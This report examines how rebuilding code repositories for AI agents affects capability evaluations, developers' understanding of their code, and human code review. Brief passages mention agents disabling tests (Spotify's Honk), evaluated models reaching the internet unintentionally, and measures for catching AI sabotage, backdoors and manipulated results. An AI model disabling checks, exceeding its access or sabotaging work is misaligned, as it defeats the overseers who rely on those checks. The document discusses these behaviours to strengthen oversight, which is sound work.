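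The higher figure is the right one here, as it is for forecasts of Anthropic's own progress. But the policy doesn't say whether a repository rebuilt for agents counts as automated research or as "general productivity". If the rebuilding lets agents do research they couldn't do before, it makes more sense to count it as automation. A tidy-up that raised output only once wouldn't meet the requirement that the trend lead to further acceleration.

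However, the result doesn't apply to other companies. A thief who copied only the weights wouldn't have Anthropic's documents and tools, and a better-prepared company might get more out of the model than Anthropic does.

CoBench, a newer Anthropic test, has a similar limitation. Models must find the root causes of problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved, and the test excludes problems that Claude Mythos Preview solves reliably. An internal model called Model 2 scored 62.8%, up from 54.8% for Mythos Preview, and Anthropic thinks 85% would correspond to replacing its research staff. On the company's general benchmark index, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos Preview, or about a month of progress by Mowshowitz's estimate. Mowshowitz suspects that Anthropic specialised Model 2 for internal work. If so, the general index would understate what the model can do at Anthropic,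 and CoBench would overstate what it can do elsewhere.

### What the European code requires

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers the most capable models, those with "systemic risk". Developers who sign must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation and minimise the risk of underestimating a model's capabilities. They must match the elicitation abilities of people who might misuse the model. They must also match the setting in which they expect the model to be used, including equivalent harnesses and tools, so a developer that sells a coding agent can't rely on tests of the model alone.

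After release, a developer must still update its risk report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the risks no longer holds. The code's examples of such grounds include further training, access to new tools, more computing power at run time and material changes in how people use the model or build it into other systems. For their most capable models, developers must also update the report at least every six months, with some exceptions.

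This covers changes in the environment better than a rule based only on new models would. But a developer may not know that a customer has spent months rebuilding a repository for agents, and the code doesn't require a new evaluation every time a customer improves its documents.

### Margins, re-tests and records

Evaluators can allow for later improvements by setting the warning threshold below the dangerous level of capability. Anthropic's earlier policy called for a margin of 6x in effective compute, which combines training compute with algorithmic efficiency. If a developer re-tests after each fourfold increase, that leaves 6/4, or 1.5x, for better harnesses and tools. Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues surveyed improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would.

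Anthropic dropped the 6x margin and a rule about using 1% of compute for elicitation in October 2024, saying the science wasn't mature enough to predict the right margin. It replaced them with a general requirement to match the efforts of potential adversaries and to estimate informally how further research would affect the results.

A wide margin causes false alarms, and the developer then has to restrict a harmless model or explain the result away. Opus 4.6 scored above the 0.6 threshold, and Anthropic turned to other evidence. Mowshowitz expects developers to change or ignore a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and argues that they should sometimes keep such commitments even when doing so puts them at a real disadvantage.

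Frequent re-testing also has drawbacks. Anthropic used to test every three months but switched to six because the shorter interval rushed elicitation and left teams too little time to improve their methods. Six months is longer than OpenAI's team took to build its entire application and repository. Under the current policy, Anthropic publishes extra risk analyses when it releases a significantly more capable model or finds that an internal model poses significantly greater risks. The policy doesn't list a change of tools or workplace as a trigger, though Anthropic could decide that such a change had made an existing model riskier.

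Running the full evaluation after every change would be impractical, so a developer could run a small, fixed set of tasks after major changes, such as a new harness, wider permissions or a larger token budget, and repeat the full evaluation only if the scores rise sharply. The European code similarly allows lighter evaluations at set trigger points. But a small set would miss improvements that appear only on other kinds of tasks.

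To compare results over time, evaluators also need to record the environment's documents, instruction files, permissions and network access, along with the versions of the model and harness. The record has to describe what the agent could actually reach, which the evaluator may not know. Mowshowitz recounts that models in one Anthropic evaluation had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times, and that the company found out only through a later review.

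Publishing the full record could expose confidential code and show attackers how to get better performance from a model. An evaluator can keep the record private and let outside reviewers inspect it, but the public then has to trust the reviewers' conclusions.

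## Whether people can still understand the system

Outside reviewers and a company's own engineers can check a system only if they can read the code, know why it was written that way, and predict what a change will do. For example, an engineer might see that the login code locks an account after five failed attempts, but not know that a customer's contract requires this or that rewording the error message will crash the mobile app. Adapting a repository to agents can improve one of these abilities while harming another.

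The three parts resemble an older account of programming. In *Cognitive Debt*, the software engineering researcher Storey (2026) cites the computer scientist Peter Naur's view that a program is a theory in its developers' minds. The theory covers what the program does, how it carries out their intentions and how it can change over time. Storey adds that each developer usually holds only a fragment of the theory, so a team can manage without anyone who understands all of it.

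### Reading the code

Much of what makes code easier for agents also makes it easier for people. In *A Language For Agents*, Ronacher (2026) says agents do best with code they can find by a simple text search and understand without opening many other files. Both agents and people struggle with macros, which are commands that generate more code. Many modern languages let programmers leave out a value's data type, which saves typing but makes the code harder to follow for agents and for anyone reviewing a change. Now that agents do the typing, Ronacher would accept longer code if it were less ambiguous. These are a practitioner's opinions, not backed by measurements.

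The individual lines that agents write are mostly simple. *When is Generated Code Difficult to Comprehend?* (2026) graded the language features in 5,027 Python files from agents' pull requests by how much skill a reader needs to understand them. More than 90% of the features were in the lowest two of six levels and less than 1% were in the highest, and the proportions were similar in people's pull requests. But a program made entirely of simple lines can still be hard to follow.

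OpenAI's standard for its agents' code, "correct, maintainable, and legible to future agent runs", doesn't mention human readers, although Lopopolo compares the aim to making code easy for new employees to navigate. Codex wrote private replacements for some public packages, including one that limits how many operations run at once. This replacement is fully tested and connected to the team's monitoring, and engineers can read all of it in the repository. But an engineer who knows the public package from an earlier job has to learn the new one, and can't look up other users' answers to questions about it.

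The amount of code may be a bigger obstacle than its style. A million lines in five months is about 9,500 lines per working day, or nearly 1,400 for each of seven engineers, and more for each when the team had only three. Few people could read that much carefully every day, however clear it was. The total includes documentation and internal tools, but leaves out code the agents wrote and later replaced.

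### Code written to save tokens

Vendors charge by the token, so a company has a reason to remove anything from its code that only people need. In *The Hidden Cost of Readability*, Pan, Sun and colleagues (2025) deleted indentation, spaces and line breaks wherever the programming language allowed it, then asked ten models to fill in missing passages of code. The input shrank by 24.5% on average, and pass rates barely changed. However, the exercises were short, and the models are now old. Getting models to write unformatted code was riskier. When Pan and colleagues told Gemini 1.5 to leave out formatting in C++, its pass rate fell from 67.2% to 11.1% because it often broke the language's rules.

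Compressing real projects hurt performance more clearly. Hrubec and Cito (2026), in *Reducing Token Usage of State-in-Context Agents using Minification*, gave GPT-5-mini up to 100,000 tokens of source code in a single prompt and asked it to fix issues from SWE-bench Verified. Removing comments and spacing and shortening names cut the input by 42%, but the share of issues resolved fell from 50% to 38%. The saving per resolved issue was only about 22%.

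They also tested each kind of compression separately on 100 issues with GPT-4.1, which resolved 46% of them when it saw the original code. Removing comments cut the input by 11%, and the model still resolved 45%. Shortening variable names cut the input by only 3%, and the model resolved 38%. With one run per condition, these differences could be partly luck. If they are real, descriptive names help both models and people, so a company has little reason to drop them. Comments are more at risk, because removing them shortens the input more and hardly affects the agent, but programmers often use them to explain their reasons.

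People don't have to read the compressed version. Pan and colleagues built a converter that restores the formatting in a fraction of a second, and *Token Sugar* (2025) proposes a reversible shorthand for common patterns. Hrubec and Cito compressed only the copy they sent to the model, but some of the model's edits still entered the project without the usual spaces. An automatic formatter could restore the spaces, but it couldn't restore a comment that was lost when the model rewrote a passage without seeing the comment.

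A language designed for models makes the change permanent. *AI Coders Are Among Us* (2024) proposed a version of Python's grammar for models instead of people, and several experimental languages have followed. The documentation for one of these, ilo, calls it a language that "AI agents write, not humans". In its example, a function that adds tax to a price, the names price, quantity and rate become p, q and r. The documentation lists the function as 10 tokens and 20 characters, compared with 30 tokens and 90 characters in Python, but the line of ilo code it shows has 36 characters.

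Other designers aim for a language that is easy for models to write and for people to read. One example is NanoLang, which Willison (2026) tried out in *jordanhubbard/nanolang* and which also makes tests mandatory. A new language can also waste the tokens it is supposed to save. Wu, Anderson and Guha (2026) found in *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* that agents working in unfamiliar languages repeatedly wrote programs that wouldn't compile, and sometimes wrote a draft in Python first.

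### Knowing why

Adapting a workplace to agents probably helps people most when it leads a team to write down the reasons for its decisions. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) uses "intent debt" to mean a lack of recorded goals, constraints and reasons. A team can clean up messy code later, but it may never recover the reason for a decision if nobody recorded it at the time. The decision logs that OpenAI's team keeps for Codex can also help an engineer who joins later.

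Ordinary instruction files seem less useful for this. Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agent READMEs*, studied 2,303 of them from 1,925 public repositories. They measured how hard the files were to read with the Flesch formula, in which a higher score means easier text:

**score = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words / sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables / words)**

The median readability score was 42.4 for Claude Code's files, 44.4 for Copilot's and 51.4 for Codex's. Scores from 30 to 50 correspond to college-level text, and newspapers usually score in the 60s.

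These scores are a poor guide to whether a developer would understand the files. One of the researchers rated 100 files as easy, normal or hard without seeing the scores, and the ratings correlated only weakly with them (0.19, where 1 would be perfect agreement). The formula doesn't take meaning into account. Files with high scores were mostly lists of short commands, while those with low scores often had the fullest descriptions of how the system fits together. A team that edited its file to raise the score might remove the descriptions that a new colleague most needs.

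Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues also classified the contents of 332 files. Instructions about testing appeared in 75.9% and descriptions of the architecture in 68.1%, but security appeared in only 14.8%. None of their 16 categories covers the reasons behind decisions, so the study can't show how often files include those reasons. The files tend to grow. In a sample of 100 later edits, 66 added instructions and 19 removed some.

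A written reason doesn't help if nobody has read it or if it is wrong. Codex wrote OpenAI's documentation, and Storey warns that generated documentation can make a team seem to understand its system, so that it's harder to notice when the team doesn't. *Code Understanding is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents* (2026) found that agents can struggle to understand code, so people can't always rely on them to explain it. An agent can also describe accurately what a program does and still miss what its owners wanted, as with Arman and Molybog's access rules.

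### Predicting what a change will do

Strict architecture should make the effects of a change easier to predict. With OpenAI's one-way layers, for example, an engineer changing the user interface can rule out direct effects on most of the code beneath it without reading that code. Automated tests also show what a change breaks.

Engineers may get less practice at making such predictions. *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) reports a survey in which engineers said they were less likely to break a large problem into parts or step through code line by line when they worked with AI. These are their own impressions, and the survey doesn't show that their predictions got worse. Tests also cover only what someone thought to check. The mobile app that depends on an error message would still crash if no test checked that message.

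### Developers tested on their code

Three experiments from 2026 compare people who wrote code mostly by themselves with people who had AI write more of it. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, Anthropic, 2026) studied 52 people who regularly programmed in Python but had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks with Trio. Half had access to a chat assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

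The group with AI wasn't significantly faster and scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz. That is about 15 percentage points, though the paper gives 17, and Anthropic's summary reports averages of 50% with AI and 67% without. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them.

Quiz scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Four participants who had it write everything averaged 39%, while seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65% and took less than three minutes longer. These groups are very small, and participants chose their own approach, so those who asked about concepts may already have been keener to learn.

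The quiz tested knowledge of a library, and the assistant wasn't an agent. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing whether people understand what an agent has built for them. They had 54 computer science students make a web page for a variant of noughts and crosses. Some used an agent that edited their files, and others used a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets. The students then answered 12 questions about their own code without being able to look through it.

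Agent users built more accurate pages in less time but scored much lower on questions about their code. They were worse at recognising their own code and at saying what parts of it were for. They weren't clearly worse at predicting how a code change would affect the page, but each student got at most three such questions, so the study could easily have missed a difference. Seven agent users accepted edits one file at a time and averaged 78% on the questions, below the chatbot group's average. Beginners with the agent built pages as accurate as experts' but understood them less well, so a teacher or manager couldn't tell from the page who understood it.

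Next, the students had to add features to their pages with only the chatbot to help. Those who had used the agent for the first version did slightly better. But they did worse once Balepur and colleagues adjusted for the accuracy of that version, which suggests that better code had made up for poorer understanding. The agent had made the first version better, though, and a company that uses agents gets both the better code and the poorer understanding.

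Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, compared the same 35 students, academics and professional developers under different conditions. Each participant wrote one short piece of Java by hand and another with a chat model, and read the description of a third task without doing it. The experimenters then planted four errors in each participant's own code and five in a ready-made solution to the third task, and asked the participant to find them by reading the code.

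| Code | Errors found | Average time | Wrongly marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s | 2.4% |
| Written with the model | 80.0% | 2 min 33 s | 3.4% |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s | 12.7% |

The model saved participants about ten minutes of programming, but they then spent 30 seconds longer looking for errors and found slightly fewer. That is a small drawback for one short piece of code checked on the same day. The difference in search time per error between handwritten and model-written code was only just statistically significant (p = 0.043), while the difference between model-written and unfamiliar code was much clearer. Participants took about twice as long per error in unfamiliar code as in code they had produced with the model, and an agent's pull request that nobody has read is more like the unfamiliar code.

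Participants didn't use the time they saved to check more thoroughly. Screen recordings show about the same amount of testing in both conditions, and ten people said they had checked the generated code only superficially. One called it "a problem for my future self".

Smaller studies are less consistent. Oertel and colleagues cite a study with 21 participants that found no major difference in comprehension with and without AI, and another with 15 in which Copilot improved performance but not comprehension. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) followed ten experienced developers using Copilot. One passed 112 of 136 tests but couldn't explain the solution, while another passed only 31 but gave a good explanation. Performance and understanding matched for the other eight.

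### Cognitive debt

These experiments tested individuals for a few hours at most, whereas Storey is concerned with teams over months. *Cognitive Tours* (Storey, 2026) uses "cognitive debt" to mean that a team has lost, or never had, a shared understanding of its system, so nobody can confidently explain how it works or predict what a change will do. Storey hypothesizes that AI lets teams produce code faster than they can build this understanding, and that this causes problems later when they need to change the system.

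Storey's main example is a team of students in an entrepreneurship course. After seven or eight weeks of fast work, they could no longer make simple changes without breaking something. They blamed messy code, but when Storey talked to them, none could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to fit together. Storey grants that the code may have been messy too. With one team and no comparison, we can't know which problem stopped them or whether they would have got stuck without AI.

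*Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026), a study of programmers' discussions, notes similar reports of people adopting AI-written code they didn't fully understand. The experiments by Balepur and by Oertel support the first step of the hypothesis, that a person who has AI write code understands it less well. Neither shows that these gaps in understanding build up across a team or slow it down later. In another well-known use, "cognitive debt" refers to weaker brain activity in people who write essays with ChatGPT, which isn't evidence about software teams.

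Agents might also reduce how much people need to understand. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* defines the debt as the gap between the understanding a team has and the understanding its work requires. If agents can make nearly every change safely, the team needs to understand less, and the debt may do little harm. But someone still has to judge whether a change is safe and step in when the agents get stuck, and both could require more understanding than that person has gained from daily work. None of the experiments tested people in that position on a large system.

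Storey doesn't think using AI inevitably leads to cognitive debt. *Cognitive Debt Revisited* (Storey, 2026) suggests that AI, used deliberately, could make a team's thinking more visible. Storey recommends holding sessions in which developers explain code they didn't write, and rebuilding a feature with an agent to relearn how it works. The Cognitive Tours prototype links users' needs, design decisions, code and tests into a guided path. AI looks for outdated stops and suggests new ones, but people choose the stops and write the explanations, because Storey expects them to learn from that effort. The demonstration is a tour of the tool's own code.

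### Before and after a rebuild

Nobody in the research described here has measured a team's understanding before and after it restructured a repository for agents. OpenAI's team couldn't have, because it started with an empty repository. Nor has anyone tested whether documents written for agents help new employees, or how well professional developers understand a large system after agents have maintained it for a year.

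A company could measure whether its engineers still understand the system by testing them before and after its own rebuild. It would give each engineer a list of possible changes and ask which parts of the system each change would affect. Agents would then make the changes in a separate copy, and the company would check the predictions against the results. It could also ask engineers to explain some past decisions and compare their answers with records from the time. The test after the rebuild would use new questions of similar difficulty. The company should score reading, explanations and predictions separately, because a gain in one could hide a loss in another if the scores were combined.

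Agents usually write more of the code after a rebuild, which could lower the scores even if the new structure helped. A second team that used agents just as much but left its repository alone would help separate the two effects. Neither team should know about the questions in advance. Oertel and colleagues hid the purpose of their experiment until the end, because people who expect a test study the code more closely than usual.

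## Human review of agents' work

In code review, an engineer uses their understanding of the system to check a change someone else has proposed, ask for corrections and approve it. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents should take over this job. It lists four goals of review: finding faults, enforcing conventions, passing knowledge between colleagues and keeping the team aware of how the code is changing. Review also assigns responsibility. If a repair to the login page locks out every customer, the company knows who approved it and can ask them why it looked safe.

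Agents can reduce the number of people who know the code even when a person still reads every change. At least two people know the code when one colleague writes a change and another reviews it, but only the reviewer knows it when an agent writes the change. Maliha Noushin Raida and Daqing Hou sorted 25,264 agent-written pull requests on GitHub by who had reviewed them. Usually only one developer on the project saw the change, according to thenote.app's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents*. Some of those small teams may have had no one else to review it.

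### Merging without a human reviewer

In the repository that OpenAI's team built with Codex, people may review a pull request but don't have to. In the usual process Lopopolo describes, Codex reviews its own change, requests reviews from other agents, and revises the change until all the agent reviewers approve it. Codex often merges the change itself, and it should consult a person only when a decision needs judgement. The title of Latent Space's April 2026 interview with Lopopolo put the share of human review at 0%.

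Few checks can block a merge. Lopopolo argues that agents produce changes far faster than people can review them, so "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". He adds that having so few blocking checks would be irresponsible in a team that produced less code. The engineers still choose the work, turn user feedback into success criteria and check the results.

Whether human review is worthwhile can depend on rare but serious faults, as an invented example shows. Suppose that reviewing a change takes half an hour, one change in ten has a fault, and reviewers catch half of the faults. Reviewing 100 changes then takes 50 hours and stops 5 faults, or 10 hours per fault stopped. Skipping review saves time if the average fault takes less than 10 hours to find and repair after the merge, as most faults probably would if an agent made the repairs. But if one fault in 200 leaks customers'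 data and does harm equivalent to 10,000 hours of work, those leaks alone add 50 hours to the average, and review saves at least five times as many hours as it takes.

A mistake is minor if someone notices it soon, the team can undo it, and it does little harm in the meantime. A misplaced button in an internal tool meets all three conditions. But restoring the old code doesn't bring back a deleted customer record or make leaked passwords secret again, and a security hole may go unnoticed until an attacker uses it. Some mistakes also get worse over time. Codex copies bad patterns, so a merged fault may spread to ten files within a week.

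OpenAI's team worked in favourable conditions. Its users were colleagues and a few outside testers, and a person tried the application before each release, so many faults could be merged and then fixed before they reached users. Few of those conditions hold for a bank's payment system. Lopopolo also doesn't report how long corrections took, so outsiders can't check whether they took little effort.

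The team's handling of unreliable tests carries a similar risk. When a test fails only some of the time, the team often reruns it later instead of blocking the change. If a real timing error makes a test fail in one run out of five, a single run has a 20% chance of blocking the change. If the change needs to pass only one of three runs, that chance falls to 0.2³, or 0.8%.

### More code, little more software

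Most companies still have people review code changes, and the extra code seems to accumulate while waiting for review. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 718 firms that use Jellyfish, a service for tracking engineering work. The August version of the paper covers about 300 million events between January 2021 and March 2026, including code changes, calendar entries and progress on tasks. It also records when each firm adopted coding assistants, which suggest code as a programmer works, and when it adopted agents.

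Chen and Stratton used a difference-in-differences design, which is called "staggered" because firms adopted agents at different times. It compares the change in a firm's output after adoption with the change over the same months at firms that hadn't adopted agents. Subtracting the second change from the first removes trends that affect all firms, such as a slow December. The design assumes that without agents, output at early adopters would have changed in the same way as at late adopters and firms that never adopted. Chen and Stratton defend this assumption by pointing out that security checks, legal approval and pilots take much longer at some firms than at others, for reasons that probably have little to do with growth.

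After adopting agents, firms added 30% more lines of code, made 20% more commits and opened 23% more pull requests. The effects of assistants were smaller, at 12%, 9% and 5%, and only the rise in commits was statistically significant.

Chen and Stratton found no significant increase in either resolved issues, which are tasks whose code has reached users, or resolved epics, which are whole features or projects. For agents, they could rule out an increase in output of more than 12%. To check whether firms were finishing the same number of tasks but larger ones, Chen and Stratton also trained a model to predict how long each issue would take an engineer. The average predicted time did not change. Reviews took longer, reviewers wrote more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision.

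*Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) reports the main figures from an update dated 14 November, which covers data up to August 2026.

| After adopting agents | August version, 718 firms | November version, 655 firms |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Resolved issues | No significant rise | +13.7%, borderline significant |
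| Time from submission to approval | Longer | +56.1% |
| Comments per change | More | +38.6% |

The new estimate for resolved issues is above the 12% that the August version had ruled out, so "no rise in finished software" already looks too strong. The agents in the newer data may be better, or firms may have learned to use them. But finished work still rose much less than code did.

Review looks like the bottleneck because output grew strongly before it and weakly after it, while review itself slowed down. Small increases in the number of changes can cause long delays when reviewers are already busy. In the simplest model of a queue, with changes arriving at random,

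**average time to approval = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)**

If reviewers can handle 100 changes a week and 70 arrive, a change takes an average of 1/30 of a week to get through review. If arrivals rise by 23%, to about 86, the average more than doubles, to 1/14 of a week. Firms seem to have limited the delay by moving people from coding to review. Woodruff reports Chen and Stratton's estimate that labour spent on coding fell by 22.7% and labour spent on review rose by 43.4%.

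Hiring more reviewers may not help quickly, since people already familiar with the code did 82.8% of the reviews. The evidence that review limits software output is also indirect, because no firm added reviewers at random to test whether output rose, and decisions about what to build or release could limit it too.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) reached a similar conclusion from different data. The study followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, according to Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity*. Autocomplete tools and interactive agents together raised coding activity by 140% but releases by only 30%. Agents working on their own brought the total increase in coding activity to 180%, but the release figure excludes them.

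Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. If A and H are AI and human effort relative to their starting levels, and both carry equal weight (an assumption made here for illustration), this elasticity gives

**output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)**

Doubling AI effort (A) while human effort (H) stays at 1 raises output by 21%. Even unlimited AI effort would raise it by only 26%, because human effort would limit output.

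### Pressure to approve

Woodruff reports a simulation in which Chen and Stratton project that, if review stays at its current pace, software output will rise by 57.8% by 2031 and then level off. If review speeds up as fast as coding does, output rises by 341.4%. These figures give managers an obvious reason to speed up review. Woodruff warns that a firm can cut approval times either by making changes smaller and easier to follow or by approving more of them automatically, and that both look the same on a dashboard.

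In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company gave its engineers a year to double the number of pull requests merged per person. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests. The company came close to the target in April 2026, when its own labels attributed around 90% of pull requests to AI. By then, each reviewer was handling about twice as many changes. Automated review covered more changes than human review did, and people increasingly approved changes without a comment.

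The shares of merged changes that the company later reversed or had to fix stayed flat. Perhaps people missed few extra faults by giving changes less attention, or the automated reviewers caught what they missed. But these measures include only faults that someone has noticed, and the data end in the month when the volume of changes peaked.

At the firms Chen and Stratton studied, by contrast, reviewers wrote more comments, and the November version found no significant change in bug reports. Woodruff had argued days earlier that most teams under this pressure approve changes without really reading them, but withdrew the claim after seeing the data. Woodruff notes that firms paying for engineering analytics may be more disciplined than most, and that a count of bug reports is a poor measure of outages. The company with the doubling target measured success by merged pull requests, which rewards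 quick approval more directly than anything Chen and Stratton describe.

Agents may not be the cause of lighter review. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) compared 669 developers before and after agent activity began in their repositories. Their reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but so did those of 228 developers in repositories without agent activity. Awan attributes the change to wider trends. Those trends could still include AI, since developers can use assistants without leaving a trace in the repository. Developers who worked with agents also tested slightly more and wrote pull request descriptions that were 76.8% longer, which gives reviewers more information if the descriptions are accurate.

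*The End of Code Review* goes further than Woodruff's managers and recommends dropping mandatory human review. It argues that agents can now meet all four goals at lower cost, and that having people approve agents' code is unstable because it looks like assurance while creating the next bottleneck. The company with the doubling target fits the second claim quite well, but the first is weaker. An agent can explain every change, but colleagues learn from the explanations only if they read them. The list of goals also leaves out responsibility. Woodruff mentions an engineer whose company required a senior colleague to approve all AI-generated code after AI-written changes caused outages. That rule adds a person who must answer for the change, which another agent can't do.

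### Measuring whether review keeps pace

Review matters more at companies whose agents help build the next AI model, because a missed fault could end up in that model or in its safety tests. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures for tracking this work. It defines oversight as understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it, and the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight the work needs and the oversight people achieve. If agents produce twice as many changes and reviewers have no more time, the gap grows unless the agents also make fewer mistakes or better tools make up the difference.

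Five of the measures bear most directly on review.

| Measure | What the company would record | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' time | Time spent on each activity, including reviewing AI output | Time doesn't show how well people reviewed |
| Faults by level of review | Faults in samples of AI output, their severity, when someone found them and what review the work had received | Later checks can miss faults too |
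| Subversion incidents | AI systems' attempts to sabotage experiments, plant backdoors or manipulate results in real work | Systems may avoid detection |
| Planted sabotage | Share of deliberate sabotage in a controlled experiment that the company's checks catch | Doesn't show how often systems would try it unprompted |
| Permission lists | Actions that AI systems may take, and the human approval each one needs | People may approve without looking |

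The record of faults comes closest to showing whether review works, but it's easy to misread. Suppose a company later finds faults in 4% of the changes that people reviewed and 5% of those they didn't. Review might be nearly useless, or the company might be sending its riskiest changes to people, who then remove most of the faults. Chan and colleagues suggest sampling outputs at random, which gives a representative picture but doesn't separate these explanations. To do that, a company would have to choose at random which changes people review, at least among those where a mistake would do little harm.

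Reading several measures together also helps. Less time spent on review is good if reviewers still catch faults and planted sabotage at the same rate, but worrying if nobody is checking the work. Chan and colleagues give a similar example, in which AI plays a larger part in high-stakes decisions while faults in its work increase.

Chan and colleagues recommend that companies start with time use, permission lists and a survey of AI's role in major decisions. Tracking faults by level of review would take the most effort. Most of the measures are lagging indicators, so a company might see a problem only after it has come to depend on the agents. Chan and colleagues want outside groups to corroborate the results, because companies would collect the data themselves and could understate how much they have automated. Some of the figures would reveal business secrets or security weaknesses, so they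 also want governments to set up confidential reporting, possibly with totals for the whole industry.

### Checking without reading every change

If people can't read everything agents produce, a company can combine several checks that require less reading. Each check relies on assumptions that someone still has to understand.

Tests are the most common substitute for reading the code, and they are more informative when they are independent of it. If one agent writes both, a single misunderstanding can produce a wrong program and a test that the program passes. Bun's tests avoided this problem because they were written before the Rust code they checked. Running the tests where the agent can't alter them also helps. *Rewriting All of Spotify's Code Base, All the Time*, by Spotify engineers Mitic and Kelly-Fenton (2026), recommends keeping these checks separate from the agent. A person no longer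 has to read the code line by line, but must know what the program should do and which cases the tests leave out, such as the account lockout that a customer's contract requires.

Sampling lets people read a few changes carefully instead of glancing at all of them. With 1,500 pull requests, as in OpenAI's project, a reviewer might pick 150 at random. If none has a serious fault, the team can be about 95% confident that at most 2% (3/150) of all the changes do. That could still mean 30 seriously faulty changes, and it assumes the reviewer would have recognised every fault. A 10% sample has only a 10% chance of including any particular change, so it can measure general quality but can't be relied on to catch a single dangerous change. A company would still have to review every change to payments, permissions or personal data, and someone has to understand the system well enough to identify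 those changes.

Review by another model is already widespread. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* cites GitHub's figure that an agent takes part in more than one in five reviews on its site. A second reviewer adds more when its mistakes differ from the first's. If each misses 20% of faults, both miss only 4% when their misses are unrelated, but the full 20% when they miss exactly the same faults. Using a different vendor's model should help, although models trained on much of the same public code probably miss some of the same faults. Neither model can check a change against a requirement that nobody has written down. People therefore need to understand what the reviewing model compares the change against, and to look at a sample of its approvals as well as its objections.

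A machine-checked proof gives the strongest guarantee. Someone writes a specification, which states precisely what must always be true of the program. A person or an agent then writes a proof that the code satisfies it, and a small, trusted program checks each step. Nobody has to read the proof, and it covers every case in the specification, whereas a test covers only the cases someone tried.

Until recently, formal verification took too much expert work for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, sometimes after repairing faults it had found. For example, Claude proved that test programs built from a library for RISC-V processors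 can't crash because of a memory error on any input below a set size, as long as they run as a single thread.

A person still has to understand the proof's limits. It doesn't cover larger inputs or programs with several threads, and a program that never crashes can still give wrong answers. A specification can also state the wrong goal. In Arman and Molybog's access program, an agent could have proved that the code always applies the first matching rule, although the owners wanted a rule denying access to win a tie. If an agent writes the specification too, a person should read it closely, because the checker will also accept a correct proof of a trivial or mistaken statement. A specification is often much shorter than the code, but reading one takes training that few programmers have.

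### Reviewing the instructions

Instruction files need review as much as code does, because they shape the code that agents write later. In OpenAI's repository, agents write most of the rules that later agents follow, including those in AGENTS.md and the linters.

A mistake in such a file isn't as easy to correct as Lopopolo's argument requires. Suppose an agent adds the line "Skip the security tests for small changes." Every later session would start with that instruction, and an agent reviewing the resulting changes would probably have read the same file and seen nothing wrong. Somebody could remove the line in seconds but would then have to find every change that had skipped the tests. In Xu and Wu's experiment, agents nearly always followed an outdated file over the code in front of them, which suggests that agents wouldn't correct the problem themselves.

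A reviewer can read a new line in moments, but to judge it they need to know whether it's true, who decided it and how it will change what agents do.

A company could let agents merge ordinary changes but require a named person to approve any change to instruction files or permissions. This is harder to do for tests and linters, because agents add to them with almost every feature, and anyone approving each addition would soon have a queue again. Requiring approval only when a change deletes, disables or loosens a check would keep the number of approvals manageable. That rule would have caught Spotify's Honk agent disabling tests, but it would not catch a new test that checks the wrong thing.
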